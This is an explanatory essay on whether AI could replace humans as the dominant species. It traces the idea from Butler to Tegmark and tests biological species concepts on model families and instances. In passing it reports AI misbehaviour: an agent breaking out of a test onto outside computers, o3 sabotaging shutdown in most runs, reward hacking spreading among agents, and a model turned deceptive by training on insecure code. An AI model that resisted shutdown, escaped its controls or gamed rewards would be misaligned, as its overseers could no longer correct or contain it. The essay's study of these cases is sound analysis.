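# Could Machines Replace Humans as the Dominant Species? What "Species" and "Dominant" Mean for Artificial Agents

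## What does it mean to say that machines could replace humans as the dominant species?

To say that machines could replace humans as the dominant species is to predict that people will build machines more capable than themselves, and that these machines will take over the position humans now hold over other life on Earth. Writers, mathematicians and heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have put forward this idea for more than 160 years. Some expect humans to go extinct, while others expect people to live on under the machines, much as horses live under people.

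The physicist Max Tegmark gave a recent version of this claim in an interview with the science popularizer Brian Keating, summarized in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 25 October. Tegmark is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He said people should regard superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outdoes humans at everything, as a new species and not merely a tool, because it could copy itself. Robots smarter and stronger than people, he said, could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He asked whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth after that and, if not, why they should agree to it.

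Tegmark illustrates this with a dispute over land in which robots decide to cover California with data centers. When people try to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots treat the people as an obstacle and call their own response self-defense. The two sides have incompatible plans, though neither hates the other. The robots already decide what gets built in California when the story begins, so it describes what a loss of control might be like but not how it would happen. Tegmark also complains that people who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of faster, cleverer machines that share knowledge almost instantly. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but the lack of one does not show that control must fail.

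### From Butler to Suleyman

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that predictions of this kind are as old as Darwin's theory of evolution. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. He treats machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, with the lever as its earliest ancestor. In his account, watches have shrunk from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction, and usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Much of the letter is playful, as when Butler regrets that courtship between steam engines seems a long way off, but it also makes an argument.

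Butler foresaw a mild form of machine supremacy. Humans would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before. The machines would have good reason to look after people, because they would need them to fuel and repair machines and to build their offspring. Until machines can reproduce unaided, Butler writes, their species depends on humans to continue. Machines could still rule humans despite this dependence, just as humans depend on livestock and still decide how livestock live, a comparison Butler makes himself.

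Butler thought the change was already under way, since more people every day were spending their lives tending machines. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If that was impossible, he argued, human servitude had already begun. But this would show only that people depend on machines, as they also depend on wheat without being ruled by it. Butler would also have had to show that the machines' needs prevail where they conflict with human ones. Boudry and Friederich find a different fault in many early forecasts. The forecasters assumed that evolution leads to ever greater complexity and intelligence, and so saw machines as the next stage, but natural selection has no such direction.

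Butler reworked the letter into chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed most of their machines. The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the idea from the novel. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, Turing (1951) reasoned that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing based his argument on intelligence, rather than on human dependence and the pace of mechanical improvement as Butler had, but he said little about how thinking better would lead to ruling. Tegmark fills this gap by comparing humans with other animals. In a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*,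 he invited people to visit a zoo and notice which species is in the cages. This is the second species argument: humans rule other animals through intelligence, so more intelligent machines could come to rule humans.

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought the language of evolution back. He did so first in two blog posts of 2015, before OpenAI existed, which a forum page titled *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints. Someone, he wrote, will probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, and even if nobody does, survival will help a program to reach many other goals. Evolution will go on, and "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". Two years later Altman, in *The Merge*, wrote that two species which both want to be the dominant one are going to have conflict, because only one of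 them can be. He thought the best way out was for humans and machines to merge, whether through electrodes in the brain or through very close friendship with a chatbot. Otherwise humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.)

The conflict Altman describes depends on the machines wanting to be dominant. The 2015 posts give a reason to expect machines to protect themselves and use resources that people need. This doesn't amount to wanting dominance, though it could lead to a fight over those resources.

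In a TED talk in April 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described a future full of AI companions and proposed that people think of AI as a new digital species. Microsoft AI's page on the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, calls this a metaphor. The technology writer McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, found the framing evocative but probably premature. By September 2026, Suleyman was using the word as a warning. NDTV Profit's *Everybody Must Be Aligned* reports that he told the BBC that unchecked development could produce a "silicon species" able to rival humans. He urged companies not to build systems that set their own objectives, earn money and own assets, because such systems would compete with humans for resources even if they claimed to value humanity.

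In an essay that same week, Suleyman attacked Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for including speculation about Claude's inner life in the material that trains Claude how to talk. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* quotes him calling this "circular reasoning", because the developers put in talk of identity and welfare and the same talk comes out. Suleyman holds that AI systems feel nothing and have no innate preferences, so his rival species would not be conscious. It would be a rival because of powers that companies can decide to grant or withhold. He disagrees here with Altman, who wrote in 2017 that the process probably cannot be stopped.

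### Models, weights, instances and agents

Butler could point to a steam engine and say where it began and ended. It is harder to say what the ruling machines would consist of if they were AI, so discussing them requires a few terms.

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the stored numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it behaves after training. Training a language model starts from random weights. A computer feeds the model a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and further small shifts make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers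 choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the weights by hand and cannot predict from them everything the model will do. This is why Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes AI as "more grown than made".

Companies usually keep a model's weights fixed once it is in use. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. An AI system is a trained model together with the software and hardware that let it act. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context (the text it is working from). A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. They start out alike and diverge as different material enters their contexts. When an instance stops, the information it gathered is lost unless the surrounding software has saved it.

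Changing a model is just as unlike anything in animal life. Engineers can train it further on new examples, which produces a second set of weights and leaves the first intact. They can also make the same model behave quite differently by changing only the written instructions, saved notes or tools that the software supplies. Or they can train a new model from random weights and sell it under the old product name.

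An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing its own actions. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Smith (2026) describes an agent as a program that keeps applying AI until the task is complete. In a July 2026 case that Tegmark described on Democracy Now!, an experimental OpenAI agent spent four and a half days on a task people had set it, in what was meant to be a controlled test. According to Tegmark, it then broke out onto the open internet and into the computers of four other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because that was the best way it found to finish the task.

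As of December 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI systems have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But they still depend on people, as Butler wrote of machines in 1863, because people build and maintain the chips, power stations and data centers they run on.

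### Four claims in one

To say that machines could replace humans as the dominant species is to make four claims, and each can be true or false separately.

1. The species claim: AI systems form a species, or something enough like one for the word to be informative.
2. The dominance claim: AI systems could become dominant, in some sense that the speaker states.
3. The displacement claim: humans would lose dominance in that same sense.
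4. The succession claim: the machines would be humanity's successors, taking its place as its descendants or its heirs.

The words "in that same sense" matter in the displacement claim because there are several kinds of dominance. If data centers used most of the world's energy but people could still switch them off, machines would be dominant in energy use, but humans would have lost no control over them, so a headline saying that machines had become dominant would be accurate but would mislead nearly everyone who read it.

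The dominance claim could be true even if the species and succession claims were false. In an invented case, governments agree to let one AI system run every large dam, power grid and cargo port. Engineers have trained it on river levels, electricity demand and shipping times, and its only target is to keep goods and power flowing at the lowest cost. After thirty years nobody remembers how to do the work without it. Towns that want their river back, or their port closed at night, ask for changes but do not get them, because switching the system off would cause famine. The system is now dominant by control, because its target prevails when it conflicts with what people want. The displacement claim is also true, at least for dams, grids and ports.

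The species claim fails because there is only one such system. It belongs to no population and has never copied itself or produced offspring. The succession claim also fails because people still live in the cities, raise children, hold elections and own the land. The system has learned neither a language nor any part of human culture, so it does not continue that culture. If its hardware failed, there would be a catastrophe, but people would remain and the system would leave no successor.

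Machines might also form a species without being dominant. For example, programs that copied themselves from one neglected server to another, with small changes that later copies inherited, might be a plausible candidate for a species while having almost no influence over human affairs.

People who make the prediction assert different parts of it. Turing's remark and Smith's argument depend only on the dominance and displacement claims. Smith avoids the word "species" in his title and writes of the smartest "type of thing". Butler asserts all four claims and calls the machines humanity's successors, although he pictures humans surviving, well fed and looked after. Altman wrote that humans will be the first species to design their own "descendants". Tegmark paraphrased that line on Democracy Now! and replaced "descendants" with "successor". This changes the prediction, because descendants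 can live alongside their ancestors for a long time, as children do with their parents, while a successor has taken over.

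## Do AI systems form a species under any definition that biologists use?

Some families of AI models count as species under some definitions. AI as a whole does not, because models that different companies train from scratch have no common ancestor. The philosopher Brigandt reports in *Biological Species* that one biologist distinguished 22 definitions and a philosopher later counted 28. The main ones are based on interbreeding, shared ancestry, a shared way of life, overall similarity, or a cluster of properties with common causes.

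All five definitions can be applied to an invented case. A company trains a language model, the base model, from random starting weights and publishes the trained weights. A hospital fine-tunes a copy, which means training it further, on medical questions, and a software firm fine-tunes another copy on program code. A hobbyist then averages the weights of the medical and coding models, number by number, to get a merged model that can do some of both. A rival company asks the base model a million questions and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the answers. The student has a different design and its own random starting weights. None of its weights come from the base model, yet it has acquired much of the base model's knowledge, phrasing and mistakes. Each set of weights counts here as one organism, although one could count running copies instead.

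### Interbreeding

Under the best-known definition, from the biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr, a species is a group of populations that interbreed, or could, and that do not interbreed with other such groups. Brigandt explains that this definition is useful because it fits an account of how species arise. Mating spreads genes through a population. If geography separates two populations and they diverge until they can no longer interbreed, one species has become two.

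Merging is the closest thing models have to mating, but there is a barrier to it. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, averaging weights works well only for models that have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and units) and started from the same trained weights. This is because the units within a layer have no fixed order, so an engineer could swap two of them, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Two networks trained separately almost certainly end up with different orders, so averaging them mixes up units that do unrelated jobs. Fine-tuned copies of one base model avoid this problem because they keep that model's order.

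Researchers can measure this incompatibility by moving in small steps along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and recording the loss, a measure of the model's errors, at each step. The barrier is the highest loss along the line minus the loss of the worse of the two models. It tends to be low between fine-tuned versions of one base model and high between models trained separately.

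*MergeSE* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether two models are compatible before merging them. It accepted two fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT, a model for program code. It rejected a version of CodeBERT paired with a version of UniXcoder, another code model, because the two differ in architecture and in how they split text into pieces.

Even models that behave identically can merge badly. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for attention, the part of a language model that computes which words in a text bear on which others. Two of its tables of weights affect the attention scores only through their product. If each table were a single number, one model could store 1 and 1 while another stored 3 and 1/3, and both products would be 1. Averaging the tables would give 2 and 2/3, whose product is 4/3,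 so the merged model's scores would be a third too high. Maurya and colleagues avoid this error by merging the products instead of the separate tables, though their method still combines versions of one pretrained model.

On Mayr's definition, the base, medical, coding and merged models could form a species, with the student outside it. However, the medical and coding models resemble each other because both are copies of the base model, and they would do so even if nobody had ever merged any models. The barrier that keeps the student out may also be temporary. Methods already exist for merging separately trained networks by matching corresponding units before averaging, and Song and Zheng list merging across different architectures as an open problem.

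Reproductive isolation matters in biology because it stops genes from flowing between populations. The student and the base model can't be merged, so weights can't pass between them, but the student still acquired the base model's habits by learning from its answers. A defender of the definition could reply that learning is not breeding, since a dog that obeys human commands has not become part human. That is fair, but the definition then leaves out one of the main ways models come to resemble each other.

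### Shared ancestry

Phylogenetic and evolutionary definitions of a species do not require mating. Phylogenetic definitions define a species, roughly, as the smallest branch of the tree of life that biologists can tell apart from its neighbors. The evolutionary definition, which the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson proposed, defines it as a lineage that evolves separately from others and has its own tendencies.

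This definition suits models much better. The medical and coding models descend from the base model by copying, and the merged model has two parents from the same family. The student is again hard to classify, because it inherited no weights but would not be what it is without the base model. Whether it counts as a descendant depends on whether inheritance has to go through the weights.

Ancestry also doesn't determine where one species ends and the next begins. If twenty clinics fine-tune the medical model further, that model and its descendants form a branch, but the pattern of descent doesn't determine whether the branch is a new species or a variety of the old one. Biologists have the same problem with living things. Ancestry does rule out a single species containing all AI, because each model trained from random weights starts a new tree, whereas all living things, as far as anyone knows,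 belong to the same tree.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of these trees. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers can state which model they started from. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members. The IBM model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and the rest are compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen have offspring, but the tree still reaches five generations. Many families are broad and shallow, with one popular model and many direct offspring, though some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

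Laufer and colleagues then tested whether relatives resemble each other. They compared the short text records that accompany each model, which list details such as its license, languages and task, and gave more weight to rare words. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would have made siblings less alike than parent and child, since two children that each differed from their parent by five random changes would differ from each other by about ten. The changes must therefore tend to go the same way in each child. Fine-tuned models drift toward English, for example, and toward more permissive licenses, sometimes apparently breaching the parent's terms. The license changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 recorded parent-child pairs, and the listed task changed in 23 percent.

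These figures describe labels such as the license, which a developer can change without altering the model's weights. Laufer and colleagues call the text records a metaphor for DNA. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from publishing software, since about 30 percent of derived models have descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

Descent among models was perfectly tree-like in the comparison of relatives, because the researchers left out merged models. They found merging considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model, but warn that if it becomes common, nearly all the models on the site could become connected in one network. Their data also depend on what developers choose to report. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model count as founders of separate families. The student in the invented case would also count as a founder, because the records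 have links for fine-tuning, merging, compression and add-on weights but none for training on another model's answers.

### Way of life, similarity and property clusters

The biologist Leigh Van Valen defined a species by its ecological niche. In Brigandt's summary, a species is a lineage, or a set of closely related ones, that occupies a niche at least slightly different from that of any other lineage in its range and evolves separately from lineages elsewhere. A model's nearest equivalent to a niche is the work people use it for, because that use brings it computing power and further development. By this definition, the medical and coding models belong to different species despite their recent common ancestor. The student competes with the base model for the same customers but is still a separate lineage.

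However, niches are hard to define for general-purpose models. The same weights can tutor children and check contracts on the same day, because the surrounding software supplies different instructions. A finch cannot change its beak from one task to the next. If each job counts as a niche, one model has hundreds of them, and if the niche is "answering any question that people will pay for", all the leading models share it.

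Biologists now use definitions based on overall similarity mainly to sort specimens. Applied to models, these definitions give different results depending on what is compared. The medical model's weights are very close to the base model's, but the student may behave more like the base model, since its makers trained it to imitate the base model's answers while the hospital trained the medical model to give different ones. Comparing weights across families can also mislead. *MergeSE* measured how far fine-tuning had pushed two models' weights in the same direction. On one measure, the incompatible pair scored slightly higher than the compatible pair (0.102 against 0.077), because the numbers in the two files do not represent the same things.

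The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that members of a species share a cluster of properties, though no single property is required of every member. Common causes keep the cluster together. Most dogs have four legs because dogs interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures. Someone who knows only that Lizzy is a dog can therefore predict, with better than even odds, that she has four legs.

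All five models meet this test. Anyone who knows the base model's favorite phrases and typical errors can make good guesses about the other four, because the medical, coding and merged models contain copied weights and the student learned from copied answers. The drift that Laufer and colleagues found suggests that developers' preferences and tools are further common causes. But the test is almost too easy to meet, since large language models in general have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, and so also form a cluster with common causes. They have no common ancestor, so most biologists would consider them a kind of thing and not a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to Boyd's theory, which defines species membership by similarity, whereas taxonomists define it by ancestry.

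| Definition | Base, medical, coding and merged models | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | One species, if merging counts as breeding | Outside |
| Shared ancestry | One branch, which could also be several species | Outside, unless learning from answers counts as descent |
| Shared niche | Medical and coding models separate | Outside, though it competes with the base model |
| Overall similarity | Together by weights, less clearly by behavior | Close to the base model by behavior only |
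| Property cluster | Together | Together with the rest |

### Kinds or individuals?

These definitions reflect a dispute about what sort of thing a species is. On the older view, which goes back to Aristotle, a species is a kind with an essence, a property that all and only its members have and that explains what they are like. Gold is the standard example of such a kind, because its atomic structure explains its melting point. Few biologists now think species have essences. Mutation can remove any trait from later members, and unrelated species can evolve the same trait, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs.

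In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a single historical object like a particular animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hull's argument starts from the fact that species evolve. Natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring. This requires a causal connection, so the generations of a species must form a connected chain in space and time. A tiger must therefore descend from other tigers, whereas copper can occur anywhere in the universe. On this view an organism is part of its species much as a cell is part of a body, and resemblance alone does not make it a member.

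If Hull is right, whether machines are a species depends only on whether they form a lineage, not on how intelligent they are, whether they are conscious or what goals they have. The base model and the versions that people made from it form a lineage. A model with exactly the same weights that arose independently on another planet would not belong to their species, because it would share no ancestry with them.

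The older view fits some software better than it fits animals. Exact copies of the base model share a set of weights that nothing else has, and those weights explain how the copies behave, just as atomic structure explains how gold behaves. But a species defined by its weights could never evolve, because even the hospital's first small adjustment would take its model out of the species.

In *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, Oderberg (2014) defends an essentialist approach and concludes from it that nobody could ever create a superhuman species. He classifies living things by their form, meaning their appearance, structure and characteristic functions. He argues that ancestry is irrelevant, just as chemists classify hydrogen by its properties and not by how it formed after the Big Bang. In his view, a human is a rational animal, with a living body, senses and the capacity for abstract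 thought, and anything else that fits this description is human too. His test case is Glog, an imaginary creature with three heads full of liquid hydrogen and a round body of clay. Glog makes plans, wonders about its own mind and could talk to people through suitable instruments, so Oderberg counts it as human, though of a different variety.

Oderberg argues that enhanced humans would not be a new species, because being cleverer, stronger or longer-lived than other people is only a difference of degree. He thinks a being that surpassed humans and also differed from them in kind would have to be God or an angel, which has no body. He applies the same reasoning to uploads, people whose minds have moved from their brains to computer hardware, and concludes that they would still be human because they would need senses and some sort of body to function.

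Oderberg mentions the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expects intelligent machines to take over the Earth as a new species. On Oderberg's principles, a robot that really could think, sense its surroundings and keep itself going would be a very strange human. A machine without a real ability to reason would not be superior to humans, whatever else it could do. Either way, there would be no superior species of machines. But if robots had taken territory from people, classifying the robots as human would not give it back.

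The comparison with hydrogen is also weak. Hydrogen atoms inherit nothing from earlier hydrogen atoms, whereas living populations evolve only because offspring inherit traits from their parents. Oderberg thinks it is circular to define species by ancestry on the grounds that species are historical. But Hull infers that species are historical from the way they evolve, rather than assuming it from the start.

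### Where biology's own definitions disagree

Some living things also fit these definitions poorly. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so the interbreeding definition does not apply to them. They can also take up small rings of DNA from distant relatives, which is how antibiotic resistance often spreads. The resistance gene then has a different family tree from the rest of the genome. Many plants hybridize with other species, and in the Ensatina salamander of California, one of Oderberg's examples, the most different varieties cannot interbreed although they belong to the same species.

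Model families resemble bacteria more than mammals. Fine-tuning copies a model with changes, and merging models or training one on another's answers can carry traits between branches, as gene transfer does in bacteria. Merging is the closer parallel because biologists can locate a transferred gene and trace it to its source, and a merged model's weights are likewise derived from its parents' by a known calculation. When a model is trained on another's answers, what it learns is spread through all its weights, and no part of its file can be traced back to the other model's.

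Most biologists and philosophers have responded to such cases with pluralism, the view that several definitions are legitimate and the right one depends on the purpose. The choice can have practical effects. In Brigandt's example, one definition treats the Alabama sturgeon as a distinct and critically endangered species, while another treats it as part of a larger species that is in no danger.

The same approach works for models. An engineer who wants to combine models needs to know which ones will merge. A company that has found a hidden flaw in the base model should trace that model's descendants, because the flaw was probably copied along with the weights. A regulator who wants to know which models are likely to make the same mistakes should include the student, whatever its ancestry.

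Even under pluralism, not every useful grouping is a species. The philosopher Philip Kitcher would allow some species to be sets of similar organisms with no shared history, and on that view "large language model" might qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that taxonomists do not use the word this way. Biologists generalize about real groups such as males and tree-nesting animals without calling them species.

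### Tegmark's definition

Tegmark called superintelligent AI a new species, using his own definition. According to InternetUA, he described a biological species as essentially an entity that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and said that AI can do both.

This is a definition of a replicator, a thing that makes copies of itself. A single bacterium meets it, but a bacterium is a member of a species, not a species itself. Sterile worker ants also belong to a species, even though they don't meet the definition. Biologists need a species concept to decide whether two organisms belong to the same species, and this definition doesn't help with that. It gives no way to decide whether the five models in the invented case make up one species, two or five.

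Tegmark had already used almost the same words to define life. In a 2017 interview with The Verge about his book *Life 3.0*, he called it "any process that can retain its complexity and reproduce". The wording makes more sense as a definition of life, although a very broad one. The biologist Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is alive because AI systems reproduce, vary, undergo selection and draw energy from their surroundings. He answers the objection that they depend on people for hardware and electricity by noting that viruses depend on cells and humans on the Earth. But even if Haseltine is right, being alive would not make AI a species, since life on Earth includes many species.

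Being copied is also a weak test of whether something is a species, because people can do the copying. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne points out in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that tools have replicated through humans for most of history. The obsidian blade gave rise to spears, swords, scalpels and butter knives, and the telephone booth to the home phone and the cell phone. Tegmark presumably means more independent replication, since his robots build factories and make more robots without human help. That independence would make them far more formidable than tools that people copy, but it would not show that they formed one species.

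### Two readings that make sense

It is still defensible to say that a base model and everything people have made from its weights are literally a species, in roughly the sense that a line of bacteria is. They form a connected lineage, share a cluster of inherited traits, and can be merged with one another far more easily than with outsiders. The argument is weaker in two places. The lineage has no clear internal boundaries, and Hull would also require it to evolve as a unit, which depends on whether models meet the conditions for natural selection.

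In this sense, many machine species already exist, most of them unimportant. A new one can begin whenever somebody trains a model from scratch and others build on it, and an old one dies out when people stop using and storing its weights. If machines replaced humans, then, many species would be replacing one, unless a single family of models came to run nearly everything.

Most people who call AI a new species are using the term more loosely than biologists do. In a November 2026 Harvard Magazine interview, *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said he finds it helpful to think of self-governing AI agents as "something like a new species". He expects that many agents will act with nobody able to control them or answer for what they do, and that people will have to live alongside them. He and his colleagues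 compare this to the domestication of animals, but he notes two limits to the comparison. People have moral intuitions about animals that they may not want to extend to software. Animals also usually do harm in a single violent act, whereas the agents in a swarm might each pose little risk and become harmful only in combination and over time.

On this reading, a species is a population of capable agents, distinct from humans, that act on their own, whatever their ancestry. An agent running on a Chinese model and one running on an American model could both belong, even if their weights had nothing in common. Of two instances of the same model, one could belong because it had escaped human control, while the other did not because it worked under close supervision in a hospital. Used this way, the word describes how the agents relate to people, which is what Tegmark and Suleyman are worried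 about. But it no longer supports the inferences biologists can make about members of a species, such as that they are related or will resemble one another.

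## What would count as one member of a machine species, and would the members be on one side?

People who expect machines to take over usually expect a great many of them, and Tegmark speaks of billions. Wolves are fairly easy to count because each has a single body that hunts, breeds and dies. In AI systems, these functions are divided among different parts. Developers copy and modify the weights, running instances do the work, and one processor may run many instances at once.

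### Candidates for one individual

Philosophers have approached the problem by asking what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2025) rejects the simplest answer, that it is the model, identified by its weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes Chalmers's reasons: a model is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much across conversations to fit one set of beliefs and desires. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data center in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next.

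Chalmers prefers a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells his comparison of this entity to an Amazon shopping cart. Servers around the world maintain the cart, but the customer has only one.

An instance fits this description until the conversation changes models, as when a chatbot passes a hard question from a fast model to a slower one. Chalmers still counts one individual, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin count two because of how language models work. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores sets of numbers that it uses to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, a prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens uses 64,000 of these sets, with 8 in each of 80 layers for each earlier token.

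The stored numbers can contain something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line. If a different model took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the stored numbers, and might end the line with "habit". Moving the same model to another server makes almost no difference, because it recomputes nearly identical numbers from the transcript.

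The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for any individual to last through it, and that the partner people seem to be talking to is therefore an illusion. The rhyming example is a good reply to his claim about connections, though it does not show that the model has a mind.

A long conversation about its own experience can also push a model out of its helpful-assistant persona and into one that claims to be conscious. After such a conversation with Qwen 3 32B, an open model, Beckmann and Butlin shifted some of the stored numbers about 15 percent toward the assistant persona. They then asked the model ten times who it was. The unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a "language model". Beckmann and Butlin suggest that one mind might be either the part of a conversation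 in which a single persona is active or the machinery that produces that persona in every conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also attributes the mind to the character, and treats the model as the engine that simulates it.

An agent with saved notes and tools can outlast any conversation. Its owner can replace the model and keep the notes, so it is hard to say when one agent has ended and another begun. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers this problem because the law cannot deter an AI agent if the penalty falls on a different one. In the paper's invented case, a household asks Claude to improve its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and somewhere in the process the house ends up using a defense contractor's network. Even leaving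 out the other companies' models, the original Claude and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen.

Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, the law must treat them as two agents, because punishing Anna will not deter Betty. The law must treat them as one agent if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants.

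Arbel and colleagues infer from experiments by Palisade Research that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. But this is only a hint, because the added sentence also makes the shutdown more dramatic, and a model trained on human stories might resist more for that reason alone.

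### One model, a million conversations

Suppose a company runs one set of weights on 2,000 servers, with a million conversations open at once. The conversations belong to 200,000 customers, each with a personal agent that keeps one set of notes across that customer's five conversations. In 10,000 of the conversations, a persona that claims to be conscious has replaced the assistant persona.

There could also be no individuals at all for another reason besides Birch's. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, asks what the digital equivalent of a cell would be. Organisms take energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas today's AI systems pursue goals that people assign to them. If an individual has to maintain itself, no current AI system counts as one.

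| What counts as one individual | Number at noon |
|---|---|
| The set of weights | 1 |
| A persona, across all conversations | 2 |
| A server running the model | 2,000 |
| An agent with its own lasting notes | 200,000 |
| A conversation | 1,000,000 |
| A part of a conversation with one persona | 1,010,000 |
| A system that maintains itself | 0 |

If a model is holding a million conversations and customers close 900,000 of them by midnight, the population falls by 90 percent if each conversation counts as a member, but stays the same if only the model counts. A forecast that AI agents will outnumber people therefore means little until the forecaster says what counts as an agent.

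The same choice affects research results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports experiments on 20,111 agents, counting each live session in each round as one agent. Fourteen of the seventeen experiments, with 16,129 of the agents, used a single model. The 20,111 agents are only six individuals if each distinct set of model weights counts as one.

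*Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels at which to count language models, and the right one plausibly depends on the question. To decide whether a model family is a species, one should count sets of weights, because they are what reproduces. A conversation normally leaves no offspring. To decide who controls a power grid, one should count agents, because they are what acts. A family with twenty sets of weights could have millions of agents at work. A model family is too large to be a member, because it is the best candidate for the species.

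### Do AI systems come as separate agents?

Looking for individuals may give a misleading picture of AI. Nugent (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, argues that evolutionary language makes AI systems look more separate and autonomous than they are. In research on evolutionary computing (programming by variation and selection), artificial life and existential risk, Nugent finds that writers give software the attributes of organisms but leave out much of what biologists say about evolution. Nugent wants researchers to consider the limits of the analogy, not abandon it, and to work with other disciplines to correct misunderstandings. In the example above, readers who hear that the model is a species may picture a million independent creatures, although the company can alter or stop all of them at once.

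Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, points out in *The Resource Frame* (2025) that developers increasingly build compound systems, which call up dozens of specialized models for brief jobs and have no lasting entity behind them. He argues that when AI helps design better AI, a development process is speeding up, rather than an entity modifying itself.

Séb Krier, who works at Google, criticizes the assumption that AI capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own" (quoted in Boudry, *What Does AI Want?*, 2026). He was responding to Plan A, an optimistic scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group replied in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that people at the leading AI companies routinely talk about the motivations of AIs because it is "useful and predictive", and that its scenario contains many AIs with different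 goals. Boudry thinks the second point misses Krier's question, which was whether even a single system has goals coherent enough to make it an agent.

The reply about prediction is stronger. When researchers trained a model on insecure code, it also began to recommend violence and give deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. Someone who thought of the model as having acquired bad motives would have been less surprised by this than someone who thought of it as a set of separate skills.

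However, the motives may belong to a persona rather than to the whole model. Beckmann and Butlin describe an internal signal that tracks how much a model favors a task. In the assistant persona, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in a malicious persona it is strong for phishing. Predictions based on these motives can therefore work well while one persona is active and fail when another takes over.

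Unified systems might also outcompete compound ones. In an exchange with Drexler on the Alignment Forum, a critic named Nate argued that dividing AI into services would miss what is central to intelligence. Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks without supervision, which gives developers a reason to build systems with stable goals. But a system can pursue one goal for a week because its task requires it, and have no goal once the task is over.

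### Whose power is it?

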